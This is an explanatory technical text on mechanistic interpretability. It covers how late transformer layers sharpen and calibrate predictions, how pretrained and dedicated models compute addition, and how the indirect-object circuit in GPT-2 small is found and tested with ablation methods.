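Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and a neuron raises the scores of ten of them by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The distribution of its effects across the vocabulary has a kurtosis of about 98, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, and a skew of about 9.8. If the neuron lowered the same ten scores by 1 instead, the kurtosis would be the same and the skew would be about −9.8.

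Prediction neurons become common from about halfway through the models and peak at a relative depth of about 0.85, or around layer 27 in a model with 32 layers. Their number then declines, while suppression neurons increase sharply and outnumber them in the last few layers. The MLPs' output vectors also have larger norms towards the end, so late MLPs influence the residual stream more than one would expect from the number of neurons alone.

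These counts depend on the output matrix. A neuron in layer 8 may be essential to a prediction because a later layer uses its output, but the test counts it as a prediction neuron only if it also affects token scores directly. The profile therefore shows where neurons start to write in a form the output matrix can use. Other neurons may have been preparing the prediction in much earlier layers.

Lad and colleagues use the ending "-ing" to illustrate how such neurons might work as an ensemble. They selected the 36 prediction and suppression neurons whose effects differ most between tokens with this ending and other tokens, and used a linear probe to test how well neurons of this kind jointly predict the ending. They interpret the result as evidence of ensembling, but a probe can usually do better with more neurons because it has more information. To find out whether the model relies on the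 group, researchers would have to remove increasing numbers of these neurons and measure how quickly the model's own predictions of "-ing" get worse.

### Adjusting confidence

The last layers also change how confident the prediction is. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If a layer halves all the scores, the probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The order stays the same, but entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.20 bits. Prediction sharpening lowers entropy instead.

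To test for sharpening, Lad and colleagues ran some layers twice. Repeating layers 5 to 7, for example, gives the order 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8. In the main experiment, they repeated five neighbouring layers, and entropy fell consistently when these layers were in the second half of the model. Some benchmark scores also improved when the repeated layers were at 80% to 90% of the model's depth.

Running the late layers twice lowers the entropy of the output distribution, which fits the idea that these layers sharpen it. But lower entropy isn't always an improvement, because a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Benchmark scores can also rise while the probabilities become less reliable, because the scores depend mainly on which answer the model ranks highest.

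Some neurons change confidence without favouring any token. Suppose a neuron writes along a direction n of length 1 that the output matrix ignores, so that W_U n is close to zero. If the neuron adds c·n at a right angle to h, the length of the vector grows from ‖h‖ to √(‖h‖² + c²). The final normalization then divides by this greater length, which multiplies every score by

‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + c²).

When c is √3 times ‖h‖, all scores halve, as in the example with three tokens. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe neurons that work this way, which they call entropy neurons. They also describe token frequency neurons, which move the distribution towards or away from overall token frequencies. An entropy neuron has almost no direct effect on the differences between token scores, so a count of prediction and suppression neurons can easily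 miss its role.

Joshi and colleagues (2025) found a related separation in several open models answering multiple-choice questions, where the later layers kept adjusting the models' confidence after the choice of answer had become certain. They also identified a direction in the residual stream along which a small change improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, without reducing accuracy. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* now calls this stage "residual calibration", which describes such adjustments better than "sharpening" does.

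### The jump in the final layer

Many models change the direction of the residual stream only slightly in their middle layers and then much more in the last one or two. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measure the change in a layer by its displacement,

Ψ = (1 − cos(h_in, h_out)) / 2,

where h_in and h_out are the vectors before and after the layer. Displacement is 0 if the direction stays the same and 0.5 if the vector turns by a right angle. The jump rate of the final layer is the increase in displacement over the layer before, multiplied by 100, or zero if there is no increase.

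Across eight open models, the final layer's jump rate ranged from 0.48 to 22.2. The model with the lowest rate makes most of its jump one layer earlier. Jumps grow during training. In Pythia 12B, the rate rose from 1.10 after 20% of the training steps to 10.0 at the end. Late layers also cancel massive activations. This can sharply turn the vector at a sink token, but a passage contains too few sink tokens for this to explain a large average jump.

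Shibata and colleagues suspected that the final layer was doing work that the middle layers could share. They trained new Llama-style models with an added penalty on displacement, weighted most heavily towards the last layers. In the largest model, with 3.4 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the final layer's displacement from 0.0758 to 0.0018, which corresponds to a turn of about 5 degrees instead of 32. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose slightly:

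| Parameters | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 billion | 55.8% | 56.2% |
| 3.4 billion | 60.2% | 60.8% |

A large final jump is therefore not necessary for good benchmark results, at least in models of this size. These models may still rely on prediction sharpening, which could happen in earlier layers or in the final layer with a smaller turn. Measuring the logit-lens entropy of each layer in both kinds of model would show whether sharpening had moved to earlier layers, which can't be determined from displacement.

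### What small models have instead

Adding two numbers doesn't require a calibrated distribution, because every question has one right answer. Once the adding model gives that answer the highest score, scaling up all the scores always lowers the training loss. Only weight decay and the limits of training keep the scores from growing.

In ordinary text, too much confidence has a cost. Suppose "table" follows a phrase 60% of the time and "desk" follows it the other 40%. If the model gives "table" a probability of p and "desk" the rest, its average loss is

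−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p).

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.67 when p is 0.6, and rises to 0.98 when p is 0.9. A language model has to get such proportions right across tens of thousands of tokens, so late layers can still improve the prediction after the best candidate is clear.

The adding model's output weights also perform the last step of its algorithm, comparing the computed sum with all 113 possible answers in one matrix multiplication. A pretrained language model's output matrix likewise compares the final vector with one stored vector per token, but it uses the same stored vectors for every kind of text. Earlier layers therefore have to convert each task's result into a form that works with this matrix.

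The test for prediction neurons would probably find none in the adding model. If a neuron's effect on the scores follows a single cosine wave over the 113 answers, its skew is 0 and its kurtosis is 1.5, well below the normal distribution's 3. Such a neuron contributes directly to the prediction by raising the scores of about half the answers and lowering the rest. Researchers who looked only for neurons with a few strong effects could wrongly conclude that the model has no step that turns features into answers.

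Feature building is just as limited in the adding model, because its embedding already supplies the sines and cosines. A language model's embedding can't supply every feature the model needs, because the meaning of a word like "spring" depends on the sentence.

Some small models do part of what late layers do in language models. In the last two layers of the tree-search model, heads suppress childless nodes by lowering their scores, though this implements a rule of the task. The small model that Guo and colleagues trained on character sequences has to reproduce the probabilities of a Shakespeare text whenever it isn't copying. The need to match a distribution comes from the training data, so small models can have it too.

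Csordás and colleagues provide more direct evidence that this need affects how a model uses its depth. They trained some transformers to predict both the question and the answer of generated mathematics problems, and others to predict only the answer. The answer-only models used more of their layers to process the answer, though this finding is preliminary because the researchers examined layer use in only four examples. On a test with longer multiplication and division problems than those in training, standard transformers reached 48% accuracy when trained only on answers and 41% when trained on both. The researchers suggest that predicting questions uses up capacity because questions are mostly unpredictable. Like the answer-only models, the adding model has a loss that covers only the answer.

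### Changing only the data

If training data shapes the late layers, changing the data should be able to reorganise a model without changing its architecture. Doshi and colleagues tested something close to this with eight-layer transformers and two artificial languages. Each sentence has a hidden tree structure in which a symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and so on through four levels, giving 16 tokens. The languages share the rules at the upper levels but have different rules and symbols at the lower ones, much as translations share a meaning but use different words.

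The best possible prediction takes two phases, which Doshi and colleagues call encoding and decoding. The model first works upwards from the tokens it has seen to the more abstract symbols behind them, then downwards from those symbols to the next token. With four levels, this takes seven successive steps. When every tree has the same shape, there is also a five-step shortcut, which does the same encoding but combines all the decoding into one final step. They call this shortcut "encoder-only", but the name refers only to the computation, and the transformers have the same design in both cases.

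With full decoding, a sentence and its translation should have the most similar representations in the middle layers, because later layers work on language-specific symbols again. With the shortcut, the similarity should peak in the second-to-last layer. Doshi and colleagues varied how often parts of a sentence were switched into the other language. Without switching, the transformers showed the shortcut's pattern. When each part had a 10% chance of being switched, they consistently showed the pattern of full decoding. Mixed sentences probably favour full decoding because the model has to work out which language's rules apply to each part.

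Depending on its training data, the same transformer can therefore build features almost to the last layer or use its second half for prediction. The amount of data also matters, but larger datasets meant more training updates, so the degree of mixing gives the cleaner comparison. Most of the evidence comes from the layer where translations look most alike, which is an indirect sign of the method a model uses.

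Natural sentences differ in structure, so the shortcut should be less useful for them. Doshi and colleagues found that transformers trained on trees of varying shape also encode and then decode. This may explain why language models turn towards prediction around the middle layers. It doesn't explain suppression neurons or changes in confidence, because decoding in the artificial languages means working down from abstract symbols to tokens, which a model could do without a separate stage for adjusting the final distribution.

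## Addition in dedicated and pretrained models

Researchers have studied addition both in models trained only on addition and in general language models, which makes it possible to compare what their layers do on roughly the same task.

### Five-digit sums in a single layer

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer model with three heads to add five-digit numbers. Each digit is a separate token. The model reads "54321+77779=" and writes "132100" from left to right, whereas people usually start with the units because a carry can change the digits to its left. The model was trained on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

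To predict the thousands digit, each head reads one column of the sum:

| Head | Column | What it supplies | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Thousands | Last digit of the column's sum | 10 |
| Second | Hundreds | Whether the column produces a carry, adds to exactly 9, or neither | 3 |
| First | Tens | Whether the column produces a carry | 2 |

A column that adds to 9 matters because it passes on any carry from its right. Quirke and Barez think the MLP has memorised the correct digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, but they haven't tested this. Their ablations support the division between heads. On sums without carries, replacing the third head's output with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

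At the next position, all three heads attend one column further to the right, so each position computes the digit it has to predict. Ablating the heads at one position causes errors mostly in that digit. The first two digits of the answer follow a somewhat different method, which Quirke and Barez haven't worked out.

The model doesn't start on the carries while it is still reading the question, which surprised them. A one-layer model would gain nothing by doing so, because its heads can read only the embeddings of earlier tokens, so a carry worked out at an earlier position could never reach the answer. A second layer removes this limit. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes a model that uses two layers and starts classifying each column during the question, as soon as it has read both of the column's digits. It combines these classifications before writing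 the first digit of the answer, and finishes computing that digit in the MLP of layer 1.

To work out each digit, the one-layer model uses only the two columns to the right of it, which isn't always enough. In 445 + 555, the units produce a carry that passes through the tens and hundreds, because both of those columns add to 9. The model uses the hundreds and tens for the thousands digit but not the units, where the carry starts, so this method gives 0 instead of 1. Quirke and Barez found that the model has a high loss on such sums.

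### One sum in a pretrained model

Llama 3 8B has a single token for every number up to 999, so it can complete "226+68=" in one step. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used activation patching to find the components that matter for such problems. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) removed more and more of the routes between token positions until the model failed. The two papers' results are consistent enough to trace a sum through the model's 32 layers.

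The MLP in layer 0 adds numerical properties to each operand. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and a third to numbers that end in 8.

The operands then don't need to interact for many layers. Mamidanna and colleagues replaced each position's vector after layer 14 with an average over prompts that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. This preserves information about the token and the format of the problem but erases everything about the other operands. The model still solved sums of three numbers, but its accuracy collapsed when they extended the replacement by one layer.

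The early layers are still necessary. When Mamidanna and colleagues copied the embeddings directly to layer 15 instead, the model answered none of the problems correctly. Layers 0 to 14 seem to prepare each number for arithmetic without combining it with the others.

Attention in layers 15 and 16 carries the operands to the last position. Both studies single out head 21 in layer 16, which reads the first operand, and head 13 in layer 15, which reads the second. Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to any token except itself and the beginning-of-sequence token after layer 16. The model still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that it could solve without this restriction. Performance collapsed when they also blocked attention to the beginning-of-sequence token, as expected if that token serves as an attention sink.

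The model could have added the first two numbers at the position of the second and passed on only their sum. The experiment shows that it doesn't need to, although the unrestricted model may still do some of this addition early.

The last position has all it needs from layer 16 on, and the MLPs in layers 16 to 31 form the answer there. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of these MLPs, or 1.5%, are enough. A linear probe can also read the answer from layer 16 on, but this is weaker evidence that the model has already added the numbers. If the vector contains the operands a and b in linear form, a probe can give each candidate answer c the score

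c(a + b) − c²/2,

which is highest when c = a + b. The probe would then be doing the addition itself. The logit lens, which isn't trained on the sums, places the right answer among the top three tokens from about layer 24.

### Building the sum and writing it out

The 28-layer GPT-J more clearly separates forming the answer from outputting it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the operands to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a representation of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into token scores. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs, all in layers 14 to 27, gave 95% of the effect of patching every MLP.

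This table combines the layers in which Mamidanna and colleagues allowed operands to reach the last position with the first layer at which Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer:

| Model | Number of layers | Operands transferred in layers | Answer readable from layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15–16 | 16 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | not tested | 39 | 0.49 |
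| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 9–15 | 14 | 0.44 |
| GPT-J | 28 | 9–16 | 17 | 0.61 |

The answer becomes readable around the middle layers of all four models, even though Llama 3 70B has more than twice as many layers as any of the others. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) found a similar order in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. The structure of the problem becomes readable first, then features of the calculation, then the digits of the sum, and finally the output token.

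Faithfulness scores from different papers measure different things. Nikankin and colleagues report a score of 0.97 for their addition circuit in Llama 3 8B, which contains only six of the model's 1,024 heads but all its MLPs. They divide the right answer's logit by the highest logit, so if the right answer has a logit of 19.4 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.97 even though the circuit answers incorrectly. They then rescale this ratio so that ablating every component gives 0. Mamidanna and colleagues count correct answers instead. On two-number sums, their restricted model scores 0.854 in Llama 3 8B, 0.620 in Pythia and 0.647 in GPT-J, so the transfer layers in Pythia and GPT-J are less certain.

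How Llama 3 8B computes a sum also depends on the prompt's wording. The restrictions did not reduce its accuracy when the prompt was "The sum of A and B is", with numbers for A and B. When the same numbers appeared in a story about John's and Jane's cookies, the restricted model solved only 0.5% of the problems that the full model could solve. In a short Python program, it solved 0.1%. Processing these prompts apparently requires the model to move information between tokens in ways that the restrictions block. A dedicated model trained on only one format does not face this variation.

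### The same network with and without pretraining

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct comparison in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, to add numbers up to 260, then trained the same network on the same task from random weights. The pretrained model reached 99.74% accuracy on new sums, while the one trained from random weights reached 94.44%.

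The pretrained version combines rough estimates with exact information about remainders. For 15 + 93, some components raise the scores of numbers near 108. Others raise the scores of all numbers with the right remainder, such as 98, 108 and 118, which all end in 8. Zhou and colleagues separated these effects by describing the scores as a sum of waves over the possible answers. Low-frequency waves change slowly from one number to the next, so they can only indicate the answer's approximate size. High-frequency waves repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers and identify the remainder.

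They then removed one type of wave from the outputs of the attention sublayers, the MLPs, or both, which left this accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High-frequency | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors match this division. Without low-frequency waves from the MLPs, answers were often off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right. Without high-frequency waves from attention, they were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size and attention mainly determines the remainder. In GPT-J, MLPs do most of the calculation, but Kantamneni and Tegmark also found late heads that take the finished sum from earlier MLPs and write it to the token scores. Attention in GPT-2 XL might likewise be passing on remainders that MLPs have calculated, which would resolve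 the apparent conflict between the two findings.

The version trained from scratch showed no strong high-frequency waves, either in its number embeddings or in the scores from its last 15 layers. It approximated the answer and was often off by one. To find the cause of the difference, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, from scratch, and it reached only 53.95% accuracy. When they gave it the pretrained token embeddings, kept these fixed and initialized every other weight randomly, it reached 100% in all five training runs.

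In this experiment, the model didn't need pretrained layers to add well. The pretrained embeddings already encoded each number's remainders as well as its size, and the 12 layers could learn to use them from training on addition alone.

The two versions of GPT-2 small differ both in what their embeddings contain and in whether training can change them, so a control with fixed random embeddings would make the result stronger. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) cites work in which building similar wave features into a model improved its arithmetic, which suggests that the embeddings' content does matter.

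A model can also learn wave features without pretraining, as the one trained on modular addition did. But ordinary sums don't wrap around like modular ones, so a model can get close to the answer by treating numbers as points on a line. *Convergent Evolution* reports that in models trained from scratch on ordinary addition, the tokenizer determines whether wave features appear. When each number is a single token, several strategies are possible, and the representation a model learns depends on the optimizer. The model that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch might therefore have learned wave features under other training settings.

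Their comparison explains a difference in accuracy better than a difference in what each layer does. They didn't test at which layer the operands first interact in either version, so the model trained from scratch could perform the steps of addition across its 48 layers in much the same order as the pretrained one, or in a completely different order.

### One algorithm or many rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that pretrained models add with the Clock algorithm, much like the small model trained on modular addition. They represent each number a by the nine values

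a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

One circle and the straight line form a helix when plotted together, so the researchers call the whole representation a generalized helix. To test it, they ran GPT-J on one sum and copied the vector for the first operand into another sum. At the best layer, the full vector raised the logit of the answer to the first sum by 8.34. A vector rebuilt from the nine values raised it by 7.21, and one rebuilt from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. GPT-J evidently uses something close to this helix for its operands.

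Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for a + b at the last position, and regard it as the main evidence for the Clock. But this shows only that the model represents the sum in the same format as its other numbers, and a different method could produce the same representation. They say they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two operands. They also found that the helix for the sum has less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, and accept that the Clock could be one of several methods working together.

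Nikankin and colleagues call this kind of calculation a "bag of heuristics". In their account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as an even operand or an answer between 150 and 180. Some directly raise the scores of answers that fit, and others supply information to later neurons. No neuron can solve a sum alone, but many of them together raise the score of the right answer.

In Llama 3 8B, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation were classified as heuristics of this kind. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit that type's pattern, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero. Removing the same number of other important neurons reduced accuracy much less.

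These experiments show that the neurons matter and that researchers can predict which problems each one affects. They don't rule out the Clock, because a neuron that reads a circle can look exactly like a heuristic. Suppose a neuron responds to

cos(2π(t − 8)/10),

where t is the sum, and becomes active only when this value exceeds 0.9. It will be active when the sum ends in 8 and at no other time, since the value for a sum ending in 7 or 9 is only 0.81. Nikankin and colleagues would classify this neuron as a rule about remainders, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the circle with T = 10. Removing it would mostly harm sums that end in 8 on either account. With T = 100, a neuron of the same kind can respond to a range of sums.

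Part of the dispute is therefore about the level of description, and the rest is about whether the neurons fit together into a general method. GPT-J's mistakes could help settle this. It gets about one in five sums of two numbers below 100 wrong. Researchers could build a simplified model from each account and compare how well the two predict which sums fail. Nikankin and colleagues have begun studying mistakes in Llama 3 8B. They found that the problems it gets wrong match no fewer heuristics than the ones it gets right, but the matching neurons support the correct answer slightly less.

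If Quirke and Barez are right about the MLP, their dedicated model relies on a table of 60 memorised cases, and its method fails on long carries. The dispute therefore doesn't divide models into dedicated ones that use a clean algorithm and pretrained ones that use a collection of rules.

### What else differs between the studies

Pretraining is only one of several differences between these models:

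| Study | Model | Numbers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | One layer, from scratch | 0–112, modular | Whole numbers |
| Quirke and Barez | One layer, from scratch | Up to five digits | Single digits |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, pretrained and from scratch | 0–260 | Whole numbers |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and others | 0–300 | Whole numbers |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J and others | 0–99 | Whole numbers |
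| Mamidanna and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and others | 0–100, two or three numbers | Whole numbers |

Tokenization makes a particularly large difference. A model that writes each number as a single token produces the answer in one step, without a separate carry. This alone could explain much of the contrast between Quirke and Barez's model and Llama 3 8B.

Qwen3-4B is a pretrained model that splits numbers into digits, so it has the same problem of writing from left to right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how it adds three ten-digit numbers. They found that vectors in its final layer vary smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential:

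Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some noise and makes an off-by-one error when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number.

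If the same is true for sums of two numbers, Qwen should have trouble with the same sums as the small model. For the thousands column of 445 + 555, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01, which is exactly 1. For 445 + 554 it is 0.999, so a tiny error in the estimate would change the carry. The small model ignores the distant column that decides between these cases, while Qwen would give it very little weight. This shared difficulty would come from the task and the tokens, regardless of training. The evidence so far comes mainly from the final layer, so it doesn't show which layers estimate the carry.

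*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) matches the task more closely, using sums of four numbers. It compares models of about 10 to 100 million parameters trained from scratch with a fine-tuned Pythia-1B. In all of them, errors on different digits changed during training in the same "reverse-learning pattern", so pretraining didn't lead the model to the procedure that people use. The comparison covers the order of learning and doesn't examine the roles of layers.

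The networks that Zhou and colleagues trained would be a good starting point for comparing layers, because they share an architecture, a tokenizer and a set of sums. Researchers could apply the waiting test of Mamidanna and colleagues to each network to find the last layer at which the operands can remain separate. If the operands had to interact in the first few layers of the network trained from scratch but could remain separate until the middle of the pretrained one, the delay would have to come from pretraining.

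## Where to look for a circuit in a pretrained model

In the one-layer model that adds modulo 113, researchers can treat every head and neuron as a candidate for the circuit. Training rewards only correct sums, so each component either helps with addition or isn't needed. If blocking a component from passing on information about the question makes the answers wrong, that component is very probably part of the algorithm.

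A pretrained language model has to assemble words from tokens, switch off idle heads and shape a distribution over its whole vocabulary for almost every prompt. Removing a component that does any of this will usually ruin the task under study, so the damage doesn't show that the component is specific to that task. A circuit search has to find the components that are specific to it, and they may sit between components used for almost every prompt.

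### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They used unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is the indirect object, "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of these sentences, and the average difference is 3.56. A simple rule gives the answer: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

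The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching. This form of activation patching copies a head's output from another prompt, but lets the change reach only a chosen target, such as the logits or the queries of a later head. They found 26 heads in seven groups. In this table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9:

| Group | Heads | Job in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
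| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy "John" to the token after it, "went" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name mover heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
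| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when the name mover heads are missing |

The circuit runs from the first layer to the last and crosses all four stages that Lad and colleagues propose. Layer 0, where they expect word assembly, already contains two heads that detect repeated names. One of these, head 0.1, feeds the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 without passing through another head. Near the end of the circuit, Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name mover heads hedge the prediction to avoid a high loss when it is wrong, which would resemble the adjustment of confidence in the last stage. The addition circuit in Llama 3 8B also runs from layer 0 to the last layer. Stages can suggest where to start a search, but a researcher who looked only at the middle layers would miss parts of both circuits.

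### General heads in a specific combination

Most of these heads do more than help identify indirect objects. Wang and colleagues gave the model random sequences of tokens, each repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more strongly than any other heads in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token. Most of the name mover and backup heads also raised the score of the correct next token, while the negative name movers lowered it.

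The S-inhibition heads are the only group for which the researchers describe no wider role. They may have one that random sequences don't reveal. The researchers also say they don't understand what determines where these heads attend.

General heads can still form a circuit specific to one task if the connections between them are specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracts circuits for six tasks, including this one, from five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. When the circuits consisted of heads and whole MLPs, removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points under one search method and 5.4 under another. But removing a component also removes all its connections, so this comparison couldn't detect differences in how the tasks connect the same components.

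Single neurons were more task-specific than heads and MLPs. Removing a task's own neurons hurt that task much more than removing another task's neurons did. But the neurons involved varied from example to example. Only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of that task's examples, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLPs. Neurons therefore give a less consistent account of how the model performs the task.

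### What the comparison prompt keeps

Whether a general component counts as part of the circuit depends on what replaces its output. Here are a prompt and a matched counterpart:

- When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
- When Anna and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to

The two sentences have the same grammar and both call for a name, but only the first repeats a name and so has a single right answer. Resampling a component from the second sentence replaces its information about the names and the repetition, but keeps whatever the sentences have in common. Zero ablation removes the shared information too.

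Suppose component G adds 6 to the score of every name because a name is due, and component T adds 3 to "Mary" because "John" is repeated. The rest of the model gives "the" a score of 4 and every name a score of 0. The scores after the first sentence are then:

| Intervention | Mary | John | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Set G to zero | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Resample G | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Set T to zero | 6 | 6 | 4 |
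| Resample T | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Under zero ablation, G and T both look necessary, because without G the model answers "the". Under resampling, only T looks necessary. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that neither result is wrong. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name, while mean ablation or resampling suits one who wants to know how the model picks the right name, given that it should output one.

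The choice of measure also matters. Setting G to zero leaves the gap between "Mary" and "John" at 3, so a researcher who measured only that gap would miss G with either method.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences that each contained three different names. Every original sentence repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would have preserved that information. The researchers also averaged each sentence template separately, so that every position kept its grammatical role.

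When they replaced all other heads in this way, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This test left every MLP in place, although the model prefers the wrong name when all MLPs after the first are ablated. The 26 heads also don't include every route to the answer. Removing some sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model left the two up to 3.09 logits apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

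Miller and colleagues repeated the 87% test with small changes. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, resampled activations instead of averaging them, or ablated heads at every token position instead of sparing the positions where the circuit uses them. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Scores also varied widely between sentences under the same method. Readers therefore learn little about a circuit from a single percentage unless the researcher also reports the baseline and the spread.

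### A first MLP that everything needs

Ablating the MLP in layer 0 of GPT-2 small makes the model prefer "John" to "Mary" on average. No other single MLP has a comparable effect, but that alone doesn't show that this MLP performs a step of the algorithm.

Resampling doesn't correct this mistake. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reports that replacing this MLP's activation with its value from another prompt changed the answer in 99.9% of cases. The paper calls the component problematic because its effect is very large but nobody has established whether it belongs to the circuit.

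The likely reason is that the first MLP mostly processes the identity of the current token, as an extension of the embedding. The other prompt contains other names, so the swap gives later layers the wrong names. When Wang and colleagues tested whether the name mover heads copy names, they took each name's vector from the residual stream after this MLP, in effect treating the MLP as part of the embedding.

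A researcher could check this by replacing the layer 0 MLP's output at each position with its average for the same token in unrelated texts. If the model still answers "Mary", the MLP contributes only general processing of single tokens. If the answer changes, the MLP must use something from the context, which it can do because two of the duplicate token heads come before it in layer 0. The researcher could also ablate the MLP on unrelated tasks to see whether the model fails at those too.

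### Heads that write the answer

The name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to. In the researchers' copying test, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The selection of "Mary" therefore depends on what directs their attention to that name, even though these heads have the largest positive direct effect on the logits.

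The choice comes from the S-inhibition heads. Their output carries two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced this output with output from altered sentences, in which one or both signals were different. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31p + 0.99t.

Here p is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to "Mary" instead. The value of t is 1 for the original name, −1 for the other name and 0 for an unrelated one. Reversing both signals changed the measured difference from 3.55 to −3.16, and the name mover heads then copied "John", although their weights had not changed. The S-inhibition heads evidently control which name is copied, more through the position signal than the name signal.

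Removing all three name mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated, an example of self-repair. A large direct effect therefore doesn't show that a late head determines the answer, or even that the model needs that head. One can check by tracing what changes the late head's queries, keys and values, then swapping those inputs. If the answer changes with them, the late head is using a result computed earlier in the model.

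The depth at which an automated search finds a circuit depends partly on the scoring method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds most circuit components in later layers, but one of its two methods selects more early components than the other. The two methods' circuits for the same task share only 23% of their combined components, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks share 56%. If a search returns mostly late components, a second scoring method can show whether that concentration comes from the model or from the scoring method.

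### Attention to the first token

Head 5.8 attends most to the start token. It attends second most to the token after the first "John", which gets less than 10% of its attention. A diagram that drew a line for each head's strongest attention would show the start token as the head's source of information, but attending there probably just keeps the head mostly switched off.

A researcher can rule out the start token as a source without an experiment if the matched prompts begin with the same token. The first position can attend only to itself, so its vectors are identical in both prompts at every layer and can't contain anything about the names or the repetition.

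The amount of attention on the first token can still matter because it determines how much the head reads from all other tokens. To test this, the researcher can copy only the head's attention weights from the other prompt. If the answer changes, the names affect which tokens the head attends to or how much attention it moves off the first token. For prompts that begin differently, multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector gives a better first estimate of what the head reads than attention alone, since attention sinks usually have short value vectors.

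### Layer numbers from smaller models

In a two-layer model, an induction head has to be in layer 1, after the previous-token head in layer 0. In GPT-2 small, the previous-token heads are in layers 2 and 4 and the induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, so a researcher who looked only in layers 0 and 1 would find none of them.

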